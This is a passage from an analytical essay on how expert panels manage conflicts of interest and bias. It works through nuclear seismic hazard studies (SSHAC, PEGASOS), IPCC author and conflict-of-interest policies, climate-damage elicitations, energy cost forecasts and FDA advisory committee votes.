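The aim of the process also changed. In the 1997 report, it was to represent the views of the whole "informed technical community". By 2012, the NRC was also referring to technically defensible interpretations, and in 2018 it made these the central goal. This partly addresses the risk that a representative panel will share its industry's bias, because a team looking for defensible models can in principle give a minority view a large weight. But the team still has to decide what counts as defensible, and its members come from the same community.

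Under the 2018 rules, the sponsor pays for the study, owns its products, and sets the deliverables and schedule. Once work begins, the sponsor should intervene only to announce changes to the deliverables or schedule or to answer questions, and should do so through the project manager. Its representatives can attend workshops as observers, who stay out of the technical discussion but usually get a set time for questions.

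However, the sponsor appoints the project manager and may suggest candidates for other key roles, including chair of the review panel. The chair and the project manager then choose the other reviewers together. A sponsor that keeps quiet during the workshops could still have had considerable influence over who takes part.

The rules on the experts' own interests are looser. A conflict of interest does not necessarily disqualify anyone, though the NRC recommends documenting it, and no single organisation should dominate the team. These rules are closer to the 1996 waste position than to the NRC's stricter 2024 guidance. The 2018 guidelines also treat motivational bias as a deliberate attempt to affect the outcome and concentrate on unintended errors such as anchoring on an early number, so they leave out the sincere distortion that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe.

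The NRC, the DOE and EPRI, who had been rivals, eventually addressed the problem of sponsors' interests by jointly sponsoring a Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States. They backed a companion study of ground motion in a similar way. The NRC expected the new studies to replace the Livermore and EPRI studies and end the conflict between them. Joint sponsorship prevents one party from commissioning a convenient answer alone, but it also gives the regulator a stake in a model that it will later have to judge in licence applications.

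### PEGASOS: operators pay and the hazard rises

In 1998, the Swiss nuclear regulator, then called HSK, decided that the country's four nuclear plant sites needed new earthquake estimates and asked for a Level 4 study. The plant operators paid for the study, known as PEGASOS, and hired Nagra, the national cooperative for radioactive waste disposal, to run it. Norman Abrahamson and Kevin Coppersmith, the project's two facilitators, and their colleagues reported the results in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis for Swiss Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (2004).

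Four teams modelled the earthquake sources, five experts modelled the ground motion, and four more modelled how the soil at each site would respond. HSK, the regulator, appointed the review team. Unusually, the reviewers reported to HSK instead of the project's management, which gave the operators less influence over the review than the 2018 guidelines would normally allow a sponsor.

The study found a higher hazard than the operators' older studies had. Abrahamson and colleagues say this was mainly because the older studies had not properly accounted for random variation in shaking between earthquakes of the same size and distance. Suppose an earthquake of a given size and distance happens once in 1,000 years and typically shakes a site at 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. An analyst who ignores the variation will conclude that the shaking never reaches 0.4 g. With a realistic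 amount of variation, it reaches 0.4 g in about 16% of these earthquakes, or once in roughly 6,000 years. When Abrahamson and colleagues corrected the older calculations, they got results comparable to those of PEGASOS.

They also examined whether the experts had behaved as evaluators. The total uncertainty in a Level 4 study has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's estimate + variance between the experts' central estimates

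Suppose two advocates give central estimates of 10 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. The variance within their estimates is 1 and the variance between them is 25, for a total of 26. Two evaluators might instead give 14 and 16, each with a standard deviation of 5, because each has taken the other's arguments seriously. The total is still 26, but the variance within their estimates is now 25 and the variance between them is 1.

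In PEGASOS, most of the uncertainty lay within individual experts' estimates rather than between them. Abrahamson and colleagues took this as a sign that the experts had tried to consider the views of the wider community. Comparing the two kinds of uncertainty is one of the few numerical checks on role separation, but survey teams rarely collect the information needed to do it. The comparison can help rule out that experts were defending narrow, incompatible positions, but it can't detect a bias they all shared.

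### Klügel's objections and the replies

The operators did not accept the results. Jens-Uwe Klügel worked for Gösgen, one of the plants in the study. In *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method*, Klügel (2005) argued that the process could greatly overestimate the hazard in seismically quiet regions through an "unconstrained accumulation of uncertainties". He wrote that the preliminary results had failed all the operators' benchmark tests.

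There is a real mechanism behind this complaint. For shaking on rock with a mean yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, the 15th and 85th percentiles of PEGASOS's estimates of that chance differed by a factor of 20. If the uncertainty followed a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the mean would be nearly three times the median. An expert's stake in the result can therefore affect the mean through the width of her range as well as through her best estimate. Widening the range to be safe raises the mean even if the best estimate stays the same, while narrowing it out of overconfidence lowers the mean.

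Klügel (2005), in *Expert Judgement Methods*, a lecture at an International Atomic Energy Agency workshop, criticized the separation of roles because the same people acted as proponents and evaluators at different times. He thought strong proponents were unlikely to agree on a position far from their own. They would more probably settle on a vague, cautious range, wide enough that no later finding could embarrass any of them.

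Klügel thought the small differences between the PEGASOS experts were a bad sign, because groups that hardly differ have very likely converged on cautious estimates. The project's facilitators drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, and the variance calculation cannot show who is right. That would take outside data, such as the ground motion from a large Swiss earthquake, and the experts had to use their judgment because such data were lacking.

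Klügel also questioned the participants' independence. Every source team included a specialist from the Swiss Seismological Service, so the teams' models were not really independent. The head of the service sat on the review team and so reviewed his own staff's work. Other reviewers were commercial consultants with an interest in future contracts. These objections are serious whatever one thinks of the hazard estimates, though a small country with few seismologists would find such conflicts hard to avoid.

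He also complained that the operators had been excluded. He wrote that the experts had misunderstood what the operators needed, including how to define peak ground acceleration. Seismologists meant the highest spike on an instrument, while safety analysts wanted a measure of the shaking that matters to a structure. The NRC partly accepted his complaint. Because the reviewers reported to the regulator, the operators did not know enough about how the process was working, and the NRC advised future sponsors to attend the workshops as observers.

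Klügel went much further and proposed that the client's own safety analysts and engineers lead the peer review. This would probably prevent misunderstandings about definitions, but it would also give control of the review to the party with perhaps the most to gain from a low result. He is fairly open about that interest in his lecture, where he gives avoiding unnecessary costs and staying competitive as one reason for wanting realistic hazard estimates. His proposal to test experts' judgments against known observations is more attractive because it does not depend on who runs the test.

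Musson, Toro and colleagues (2005) replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* that the operators' benchmark tests were simply other hazard calculations, often with questionable assumptions, which naturally gave different answers and did not validate anything. They also called some of Klügel's arguments about uncertainty misconceived and pointed out that his attack had appeared before readers could see the PEGASOS report.

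Almost everyone in the dispute, including those who responded to Klügel, had ties to the operators or the process. One reply had ten authors, including PEGASOS facilitators and at least one of the project's ground-motion experts. Budnitz, Cornell and Morris (2005), who responded in a separate *Comment*, had all served on the original SSHAC committee. The NRC later wrote that others had refuted the charge of accumulating uncertainties, but it had co-sponsored that committee. Coppersmith, a former committee member and PEGASOS facilitator, was also deeply involved in preparing the 2012 guidelines.

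Wang, of the Kentucky Geological Survey, was further from the project and sympathised with Klügel, but blamed the underlying method more than the experts. He noted that Switzerland has about 2,200 years of earthquake records, but the analysis estimated shaking with a return period of 10,000 years. He also thought it was a mistake to compare such results with historical observations, and this objection also weakens Klügel's benchmarks.

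The facilitators have the better argument on the size of the hazard, because their explanation for the increase is specific and anyone with the older calculations can check it. They have no comparable answer to the objection about the reviewers' independence, which concerns who held which role and does not depend on the hazard estimates. The operators' organisation, Swissnuclear, later commissioned a refinement project with new site data, an updated earthquake catalogue and newer ground-motion models. It kept the SSHAC method, though the regulator's preference for that method may explain this better than a change in Swissnuclear's own view.

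### Does the stake disappear?

Role separation makes it harder for evaluators to act on a stake unnoticed, though they still have their employers, reputations and hopes of future contracts. An evaluator who wants a lower hazard estimate has to reduce a weight or remove a branch, give a written reason, and defend it to colleagues and reviewers. The NRC requires enough documentation for an outsider to reproduce the analysis, so a critic can restore the branch and see how much the result changes.

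However, the critic can't see the evaluator's motive. If she assigns a weight of 0.2 and gives a sensible explanation, the critic can't tell whether that reasoning persuaded her or she used it as an excuse. If she disclosed her ties in the way the 1996 waste position required, the critic would know which choices to examine first. Even then, the process works best when only one person has an unusual interest. If everyone on the team works for the same industry, nobody may think to challenge an assumption they all find convenient.

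The closest thing to a repeat test comes from Yucca Mountain. About a decade after its 1996 study of volcanic hazard, the DOE commissioned a new Level 4 analysis because the NRC worried that new data might change the answer. The experts had new boreholes to examine and better methods, but their estimates had much the same centre and spread as the old ones. This is evidence of stability, as the NRC says, but six of the eight experts had served on the first panel and the sponsor was the same. Two panels with different sponsors and no shared members would be a better test for shared bias. The Livermore and EPRI studies came close to providing such a test, but the jointly sponsored studies that replaced them do not.

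## How did climate assessments balance experts with positions to defend?

Earthquake studies ask experts to set their own models aside before judging everyone's. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, lets its authors keep their positions and tries to put people with different positions on the same team. Some researchers who interview climate experts individually publish each person's estimate separately, without trying to reconcile the positions.

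### The 2010 review of the IPCC

Volunteers write the IPCC's reports. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the elected scientists who lead each working group choose among them. For its sixth assessment, the IPCC chose 743 people from about 2,827 nominations. It selects for expertise and tries to include a mix of regions, men and women, newcomers and veterans, and scientific, technical and socio-economic views.

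The InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, reviewed how the IPCC worked after errors in the panel's fourth assessment became public. Its report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), found that the IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing authors, though some working-group leaders had set their own. Most people who wrote to the council supported the author teams, but few knew why the IPCC had chosen some candidates over others. Scientists from developing countries complained that their governments sometimes put politics ahead of qualifications when nominating candidates.

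The IPCC also had no conflict-of-interest policy for its leaders or authors. Only its secretariat staff had to follow such rules, which came from their UN employers. Critics had questioned the IPCC chair's work as an adviser and board member for energy companies. The council did not investigate whether the critics were right but concluded that the IPCC needed a policy because it gave expert judgments on matters of great public importance.

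A varied team offers limited protection if a chapter's lead authors can ignore the other members. Lead authors largely decide which views a chapter discusses, and the council heard that some left out work they disagreed with. The council also examined the well-known false claim that Himalayan glaciers would very probably disappear by 2035 if warming continued. Before publication, a reviewer pointed to measurements suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The writing team replied that it could not obtain the reference, and the claim stayed in.

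The council recommended that lead authors document the range of views they had considered, and that review editors, who oversee the handling of comments, check that the lead authors had considered those views. But the working-group leaders responsible for a report also choose its review editors, and the council pointed out that a truly independent review would need someone else to appoint them.

### Why conflicts are restricted and views are balanced

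The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011 and last amended it in 2024. Under the current policy, someone has a conflict of interest if they could secure "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. Strongly held views count as bias instead, and the people choosing the team are responsible for balancing them.

The group that drafted the policy took this distinction from the US National Academy of Sciences. In a background paper, *Task Group on Conflict of Interest Policy* (2011), the group explained that it wanted author teams to cover a range of views and did not want to exclude business. It also had to keep the rules light enough for volunteers. Most international organisations had written their rules for salaried officials, and the group thought similar ones might discourage scientists from taking part.

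Another reason to treat opinions and financial interests differently is that opinions are easier to balance. An author who thinks climate models exaggerate warming will usually say so and give reasons, which a colleague who disagrees can answer. But authors may never mention that they own shares in a carbon-capture company. Adding a colleague with shares in a solar company does not cancel the problem, because each might favour their own technology in a different part of the chapter.

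The distinction is harder to apply to people than to define. The task group noted that under the Academy's rules, an expert so committed to a view that they will not consider contrary evidence can be unfit to serve, even with no money involved. Employment is harder still to classify. A job with an interested company is a financial interest that an author may have to disclose, but it also brings a perspective that the team may need, and the IPCC expects its teams to include people with different affiliations. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) found that 6% of the 2022 emissions-reduction report's authors worked in the private sector, including at Saudi Aramco, Chevron and Toyota.

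At the time of the task group's survey, the World Health Organization (WHO) balanced interests as well as views. It could let an expert with a significant interest take part, but no more than half of a team could have declared interests, and the chair generally had to have none. The IPCC has no such cap. It tries to resolve each conflict individually, which is stricter for the person concerned but does not prevent a team from consisting largely of people whose ties fall just short of a conflict.

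### What authors disclose and who decides

The policy applies to the IPCC's leaders, its lead authors and review editors, and the professional staff who support them. It leaves out contributing authors, who supply material but do not control the text. Everyone it covers fills in a form before starting work and reports changes every year.

On the form, authors disclose jobs and consulting, research funding, investments, patents and other intellectual property, expert testimony, and posts on boards or advisory committees. They also report who pays for their IPCC travel and whether the work could harm the interests of people close to them, such as siblings or colleagues. They don't have to report broadly diversified funds that they do not control. The question on public statements covers only testimony in regulatory, legislative or judicial proceedings. A scientist who has argued one side in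 newspapers for twenty years would have to mention it only under a catch-all question about anything that others might see as affecting her objectivity.

The working group's leaders evaluate each author's form. If they find a conflict, the author can resolve it, for example by selling shares or staying out of the relevant discussions. In exceptional cases, an author with an unresolved conflict can stay if they offer a unique contribution and the IPCC can keep the conflict from harming the report. A separate conflict-of-interest committee must approve each exception and publish the conflict and its reasons for allowing it. This resembles the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's exception for unique knowledge, but adds a duty to explain each use publicly.

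The committee also reviews the IPCC's own leaders and hears difficult cases. The task group had proposed five members with relevant expertise, appointed by the IPCC's parent organisations to give the committee some independence. The governments instead chose the IPCC's thirteen elected executives, plus two members with legal expertise from the parent organisations. Members cannot consider their own cases but judge those of colleagues they work with.

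Apart from those published exceptions, the IPCC keeps the forms confidential and destroys them five years after the assessment ends. Confidentiality may make volunteers more willing to disclose, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether authors with a particular tie wrote more favourably about a technology. The 1996 position on nuclear waste allowed such a check because it made experts' ties and individual judgments public.

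### A committee that found no conflicts

The *Review of the IPCC Conflict of Interest (COI) Policy* (IPCC, 2016) describes the first ten meetings of the IPCC's conflict of interest committee. In March 2013, the committee reviewed forms from all 45 members of the IPCC's two governing bureaux and found no conflict of interest, though it cleared one member only after asking for more detail. Candidates in the 2015 elections submitted 87 forms. A few raised issues, which the committee settled before the vote.

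This could mean that the IPCC's leaders had few conflicts, but the committee often had too little information to know. The form then had only three questions, and by June 2015 most candidates had answered all three with just "No". The committee asked candidates to elaborate, and in some cases checked their CVs instead. It told the IPCC that the process should not work this way and recommended a new form. The form now in use is longer and has more specific questions, but it still depends on people reporting their own interests.

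The most common problem was ties to governments. Some of the scientists who led the IPCC's work also represented their countries in climate negotiations. The committee decided that one working-group leader had no conflict, but advised her not to negotiate on topics she dealt with at the IPCC. It also recommended that executives not sit with their national delegations when governments approve a report.

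This record covers office-holders and candidates. The working groups handled authors' forms themselves and reported on them to the committee each year. The review gives no count of the conflicts they found among authors.

### Authors who hold patents

The forms are confidential, so Thorstensen (2015), in *Patent-holders on expert committees*, looked for publicly recorded interests. He matched the names of contributors to IPCC reports against patent databases and counted those with patents or applications related to climate technology. His counts include editors and reviewers as well as authors.

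| IPCC report or meeting | Contributors | With patents |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture and storage, 2005 | 140 | 27 (19%) |
| Expert meeting on geoengineering, 2011 | 67 | 2 (3%) |
| Chapters covering geoengineering, 2013 report on physical science | 151 | 6 (4%) |
| Mitigation of climate change, 2014 | 271 | 16 (6%) |

The percentages varied widely between chapters. In the 2005 report, 8 of the 11 contributors to the chapter on turning carbon dioxide into minerals and industrial products held patents, while none of the contributors to the introduction did.

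Before the 2011 meeting, the campaign organisation ETC Group complained that asking geoengineering scientists whether the subject needed more research was "like asking a group of hungry bears if they would like honey". Its concern about patents applied much more to the carbon-capture report than to the meeting. Its other concern, that geoengineering researchers would naturally favour more research in their field, does not depend on patents.

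Knowing where an expert worked was little help in predicting whether they held a patent. In the carbon-capture report, 25% of the academics held one, compared with 27% of the people from business. A reader who treated the academics as neutral and discounted only the people from business would have missed most of the patent-holders.

Thorstensen shows that these interests were present, but not that they affected the wording of the reports. Patents also tend to go with expertise. Other studies he cites found that senior academics hold more of them, so a team of the best engineers will probably include some inventors. The 2005 report predates the conflict-of-interest policy, and the lower share in 2014 may simply reflect a broader subject. Finding an effect would require comparing how patent-holders and others handled the same text.

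### Authors and their home governments

Crippa and Bayer made this kind of comparison for national ties. Before the IPCC publishes a report, governments comment on a draft of its Summary for Policymakers, and the report's authors decide which changes to make. Crippa and Bayer collected all 4,954 government comments on the 2022 summary about cutting emissions. They dropped those that were purely editorial, came from the European Union or could not be tied to a single point in a single passage, which left 3,646. They then identified the authors responsible for each passage and where those authors worked.

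In one comment from the United States, the authors were asked why solar power had a 3% share of electricity and onshore wind 6% when both had about the same capacity. They rewrote the caption to explain that wind turbines produce more electricity per unit of capacity. The two chapter teams responsible for the passage had 24 members, three of whom worked at American universities. The comment was good, and authors from any country might have accepted it, so single cases cannot show favouritism.

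Crippa and Bayer therefore used a statistical model:

chance of acceptance = β × share of authors from the commenting country + country effect + passage effect

The country effect controls for some governments writing better comments in general, and the passage effect controls for authors changing some passages readily, whoever asks. The model then tests whether Britain, for example, has more comments accepted than usual where more of the authors work in Britain. For academic authors, each extra percentage point in the commenting country's share of the team was associated with a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in the chance of acceptance (β). The predicted chance rose from 43% when the team had no academics from the commenting country to 63% when they made up about a third of it.

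Crippa and Bayer do not think governments put pressure on the authors, because they found no clear effect for authors outside universities and research institutes, some of whom worked for ministries and would be the easiest to pressure. They suggest that academics favour their home governments because governments influence research funding and appointments. But the estimate for the non-researchers was about as large as that for academics and institute researchers combined, though less certain, so the comparison is weak evidence about motives.

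The model also does not rule out an innocent explanation. If British officials consult British academics before commenting, their comments may be especially good on the passages those academics know best. Crippa and Bayer checked that governments did not comment more often where they had more authors, and allowed for how long, readable and technical the comments were, but these checks do not measure whether a comment was scientifically right.

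Crippa and Bayer's experiment did not reproduce the effect. They invited 1,201 current and former IPCC authors to a survey, and 167 of them judged six invented government comments, each randomly labelled as coming from their own country or another. Respondents were slightly less likely to accept comments labelled as coming from their own country, but the difference could easily be chance, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Crippa and Bayer note that IPCC authors normally decide in teams with the full report at hand, while these respondents decided alone and may have wanted to look impartial. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

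If the effect is real, the conflict-of-interest policy would do little to prevent it. Most authors work in a country whose government comments on the draft, and the hope of future grants is too speculative to count as a current interest. Having authors from other countries decide on each government's comments would address the problem without requiring proof of motive.

### Natural scientists and economists

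An IPCC team has to agree on a text, which can blur its members' differences. The economist William Nordhaus wanted individual estimates, so for *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994) he interviewed 19 people in detail about the economic damage that warming might cause. He chose them from the natural sciences, economics, other social sciences and technology, and listed their names and affiliations in the paper.

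Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, later reused the individual answers to Nordhaus's survey, which had asked about three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175, and 6°C by 2090. Eighteen people answered the questions about economic losses. For 3°C, two expected a loss of less than 0.3% of world output and two expected more than 15%, at least a fiftyfold difference. On average, natural scientists gave much higher estimates than a group of mostly mainstream economists, and environmental economists' estimates fell in between.

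Published studies had given little sign of such wide disagreement. Roughgarden and Schneider extended the estimates from four of them to the whole world, which gave losses of about 1.9% to 2.9% for 3°C of warming. Nordhaus had a position to defend, since his own economic model assumed 1.33%, less than any of the four. He interviewed people who disagreed with him and reported the gap, which gave others the means to challenge his figure.

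Part of the gap arose because respondents counted different things as damage. Those who expected large losses tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, which record goods and services with a market price. The loss of a species may matter greatly to a biologist but barely appear in those accounts. Economists and biologists can reach different answers without having a financial stake, because their training makes different kinds of harm easier to see.

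As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average of such answers depends on whom the organisers invite. It may also be a figure that nobody believes. For example, if nine economists each expect a loss of 1% and nine natural scientists each expect 15%, the average is 8%.

For this reason, several decision analysts whom Roughgarden and Schneider cite advise against combining experts who start from different basic assumptions. Roughgarden and Schneider combined Nordhaus's experts for much of their analysis anyway, because he had interviewed only a few natural scientists, but they also showed the groups separately so readers could see what went into the total.

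Individual answers are also useful in practice. Roughgarden and Schneider could use them to turn each person's estimates into a curve, where the loss from T degrees of warming is a × T^b. Someone who expects a loss of 2% at 3°C and 8% at 6°C has an exponent b of 2, the value Nordhaus assumed in his model. Someone who expects losses of 2% and 16% has an exponent of 3, which means damage grows much faster as the world warms. When Roughgarden and Schneider ran the model with the range of damage estimates instead of Nordhaus's single estimate, the recommended carbon taxes were mostly much higher, and occasionally lower. A government needs to see that range if it wants to insure against a bad outcome.

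### One dissenter among sixteen

Granger Morgan and David Keith found a different pattern of disagreement when they interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists for *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995). They chose people for their standing in the field rather than at random. Among other things, they asked each scientist for a probability distribution of how much the world would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled.

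Morgan and Keith plotted each scientist's probability distribution for warming separately, so readers could see both the broad agreement and the exception. Most of the distributions overlapped, with best estimates of a few degrees. One scientist gave a very narrow distribution centred on about 0.3°C. He was nearly certain that the warming would be smaller than almost all his colleagues thought plausible.

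An average would have distorted this picture in two ways. If fifteen experts have a best estimate of 3°C and one has 0.3°C, the average is 2.8°C, which barely reflects the dissenter's view. But he can dominate the average probability of an unlikely outcome, as one worried expert could in the volcano example. If the fifteen each see a 2% chance that the warming will be below 1°C, while the dissenter is practically certain of it, the average is about 8%, four times what nearly everyone on the panel believes.

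### Does balance give fringe views too much weight?

Critics of balance can point to that second calculation. If one climate scientist in a hundred expects almost no warming, a panel of sixteen that includes one of them gives the view about six times its share of the field. An organiser who wants to look fair, or a sponsor who wants a lower estimate, can create this imbalance by inviting one more person. Even if nobody averages the panel's answers, a chart with sixteen equal bars may suggest that each view has about the same support in the field.

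The InterAcademy Council advised the IPCC that authors should consider all reasonable views, but that these "need not be given equal weight or even described fully". This means a report doesn't have to present every eccentric theory on equal terms with mainstream views. However, it leaves lead authors to decide how much weight each view gets, and the council had warned that they tend to give their own views too much.

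The usual reply is that balance exposes a disagreement that an average or an agreed text would hide. This works best when organisers publish individual answers, because readers can then see that the low estimate came from one of the sixteen experts and ask for the reasons. It works poorly if they invite a dissenter but report only the combined figure. Organisers should also explain how they chose the panel and roughly how common each view is in the field, because the number of panellists who hold a view doesn't show how common it is or, as Keith warned, how likely it is to be right. Where suitable test questions exist, weighting experts by their accuracy on them could settle some of these disputes without counting how many experts hold each view.

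The two climate elicitations show why it can be hard to tell a fringe view from a valuable minority at the time. The world has warmed by more than 1°C since the late nineteenth century, although carbon dioxide has not yet doubled, so the estimate of 0.3°C was almost certainly far too low. The natural scientists who expected heavy economic losses, a small minority among Nordhaus's respondents, look better in hindsight. Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed* reports that economists who had published on climate change later expected far larger losses than older surveys had found. PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* describes a still larger survey, in which 738 climate economists were more worried than economists had been five years earlier. These surveys record opinions rather than losses, and economists who choose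 to study climate change may be unusually concerned about it.

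## How much do ties change expert judgments where the effect has been measured?

Procedures for nuclear, earthquake and climate studies were written on the assumption that a stake in the outcome could distort an expert's judgment, but with little evidence of how much. The best measurements come from energy forecasts, votes on new drugs, and laboratory experiments that paid students to mislead each other.

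### Forecasts of energy costs

*The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) pooled answers from 67 experts in three elicitations. Each expert estimated how much a nuclear reactor would cost to build in 2030, in dollars per kilowatt of capacity, if governments spent a given sum on nuclear research each year. A Harvard team questioned 25 experts in the United States online, and the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei, an Italian research institute, questioned 30 in Europe. The other 12 filled in paper forms at a meeting for a 2013 study by Ahmed Abdulla, Inês Azevedo and Granger Morgan. The pooled data include their answers only for current types of large reactor and existing research budgets. These answers make up 3% of the estimates and provide little evidence about affiliation on their own.

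About 27% of the experts worked in industry, 45% for public bodies and 28% at universities. Anadón and colleagues estimated the effect of affiliation with a model of this form:

ln(cost) = constant + β × ln(research spending) + affiliation + region + reactor type + error

With academics as the baseline, the affiliation coefficient was 0.312 for industry and 0.141 for public bodies. Anadón and colleagues read these as gaps of roughly 31% and 14%, a common approximation for log coefficients, but the exact conversion (e^0.312 = 1.37) gives 37% and 15%. If an academic expected a reactor to cost $4,500 per kilowatt, someone from industry would typically have expected about $6,150 for the same type of reactor, region and research budget.

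Experts in the nuclear industry gave higher cost estimates than academics did. Anadón and colleagues suggest that people in industry think more about rising costs for labour, materials, licensing and permits, which academics rarely deal with. Stakes could also explain the gap. A company that hopes for subsidies has a reason to stress how expensive reactors are, and a professor who hopes for a research grant has a reason to promise cheap ones. But a desire to sell reactors would have explained lower industry estimates just as easily, so the stake explanation is hard to test with these data.

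Experts in the United States gave estimates about 20% lower than those in Europe. Anadón and colleagues think this could be because Europe had more recent experience of building reactors, including projects that ran over budget. If so, experience of construction mattered about as much as who employed the experts. Estimates also varied widely within each group. The model explained about 23% of the variation in estimates, and adding a separate term for each expert raised this to 62%.

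The gap between industry and academics is probably less certain than the basic model makes it look. The 393 estimates behind it came from only 67 people, and the model treats errors in one person's answers as unrelated to each other.

Affiliation had no clear effect on how uncertain the nuclear experts were. Anadón and colleagues measured uncertainty as the difference between an expert's 90th and 10th percentile estimates, divided by the median. The average was 0.58. Experts from industry and public bodies gave ranges about 6% wider than academics did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

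Later work by the same researchers gave different results. *The effects of expert selection, elicitation design, and R&D assumptions* (Verdolini, Anadon and colleagues, 2015) found that affiliation did not affect the central estimates for solar power. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) pooled 16 elicitations with 169 experts on five energy technologies. It found that private-sector experts were generally more confident than academics and people from public bodies, although the effect varied by technology.

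Affiliation can therefore change the central estimate, the stated uncertainty or neither, depending on the technology. A survey team can't use the 37% from nuclear power as a correction for other technologies.

### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs, including whether to approve them. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011 with the financial interests they had reported. The sponsor is the company whose product the committee is considering.

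| Member's financial ties | Odds of a pro-sponsor vote, compared with members without ties |
|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times as high |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times as high (could easily be chance) |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 times as high |

Odds are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so these figures look larger than the changes in probability. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) reports that members overall had a 52% chance of voting for the sponsor, compared with 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor and 84% for those who sat only on the sponsor's advisory boards.

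*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Quarterly, 2014) reports that committee members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and a competitor had lower odds of voting for the sponsor than members with no ties. Ties to several firms might cancel out, because a member who takes money from two rivals gains little by favouring one. Several companies may also seek out the same leading specialists, who may be harder to impress.

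Pham-Kanter has good evidence that exclusive ties go with favourable votes, but weaker evidence that adding ties to a competitor removes the effect. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.75 for members with ties to both sides, which includes the 1.49 for those with ties only to the sponsor. The advisory-board figure is also imprecise, with an interval of about 1.6 to 15.

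The typical effect on a committee was also small. About 13 or 14 members voted on each question, and at a typical meeting about 13% of the participants had a conflict. Even if every conflict was a tie to the sponsor alone and raised the chance of a favourable vote by 11 percentage points, the sponsor would gain only about one extra vote in every five questions. This could still decide a close vote, especially if several members sat on the sponsor's advisory boards.

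In another analysis of FDA committees, the effect depended on how a conflict was defined. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval with the FDA's narrow measure. With a broader measure, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' expertise and other characteristics predicted their votes better than their finances did.

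Cooper and Riskind also found that after an act of Congress effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise on the committees fell sharply and votes for approval went up. If financial ties had been the main reason for favourable votes, excluding the people who had them should have reduced approvals.

### Why a vote may respond more than an estimate

An FDA committee member who owns shares in the sponsor could gain from a favourable vote within days. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, the FDA acted in line with its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021. By contrast, an engineer who gave Anadón and colleagues a low cost estimate for 2030 had little prospect of selling a reactor because of it, since her answer was one of many in a research paper.

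The companies can also find out how a committee member voted. A doctor who votes against a firm may worry about losing her place on its advisory board or feel disloyal to people she knows. Anonymous survey respondents face much less of this pressure, although they may still want their field to look good.

Votes are also all or nothing, so a voting gap of 11 percentage points doesn't mean that ties shifted beliefs by 11 points. Suppose a member votes yes if she is more than 50% sure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. If friendly feelings towards the sponsor raise her confidence from 48% to 52%, her vote changes, but her answer on a survey would move by only four points. If they raise it from 20% to 40%, her survey answer moves by 20 points and her vote stays the same.

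### Why a gap between groups is not a measure of bias

People with ties to an industry also tend to know different things from people without them. This is the main problem with all the comparisons above, and it applies equally to any gap between company and university researchers in an AI survey. An engineer who has watched a reactor project run over budget has a salary from the industry and information that most professors lack. Both may affect her estimate, and the survey records only the total:

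observed gap = effect of the stake + effect of knowledge + effect of who acquires the tie

The data in the nuclear study fit two explanations of the 37% gap that Anadón and colleagues found. Loyalty to the industry could have lowered its experts' estimates by 10% while better knowledge of construction raised them by 52%. These effects multiply, so together they give 0.90 × 1.52 = 1.37. Or knowledge could have had no effect, and a wish for subsidies could have raised the estimates by 37%. The experts' stake in the industry lowers their estimates in the first explanation and raises them in the second.

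The third effect matters especially for the drug committees. A company choosing people for its advisory board will probably prefer doctors who already like its products. Those doctors might have voted for the company even without the appointment. The 84% figure for advisory boards could therefore reflect both the companies' choice of doctors and the appointment's effect on how those doctors voted.

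Patients who speak at FDA drug advisory meetings can also have both a stake in the decision and relevant experience. A patient who got better on a drug has a reason to want it approved and also knows something about whether it works. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* describes a study of 161 meetings, where 43% of the public speakers reported a conflict of interest. Support for approval was strongest among speakers with a conflict and among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug.

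Statistical controls help only where researchers have measured the relevant difference. The nuclear model controlled for region and reactor type but not for whether an expert had managed a construction project. It also included a separate term for each expert, but these terms could not isolate the effect of affiliation because each expert appeared under only one affiliation. Researchers would learn more by following people before and after they joined or left a company, although a change of job can also bring new information that affects their judgments.

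Another check is to compare the estimates with actual costs later. If reactors in 2030 cost what the industry experts predicted, it will be hard to call their higher estimates biased. But inaccurate estimates would not prove a motive, since people can be wrong about costs for many reasons. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites evidence that experts predict energy costs poorly, especially for new technologies.

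Asking people whether their ties affect them is not much use. The Incidental Economist describes a survey of radiation oncologists in which only 5% thought gifts might affect them, but a third thought gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. Many of the oncologists must have been wrong about either themselves or their colleagues.

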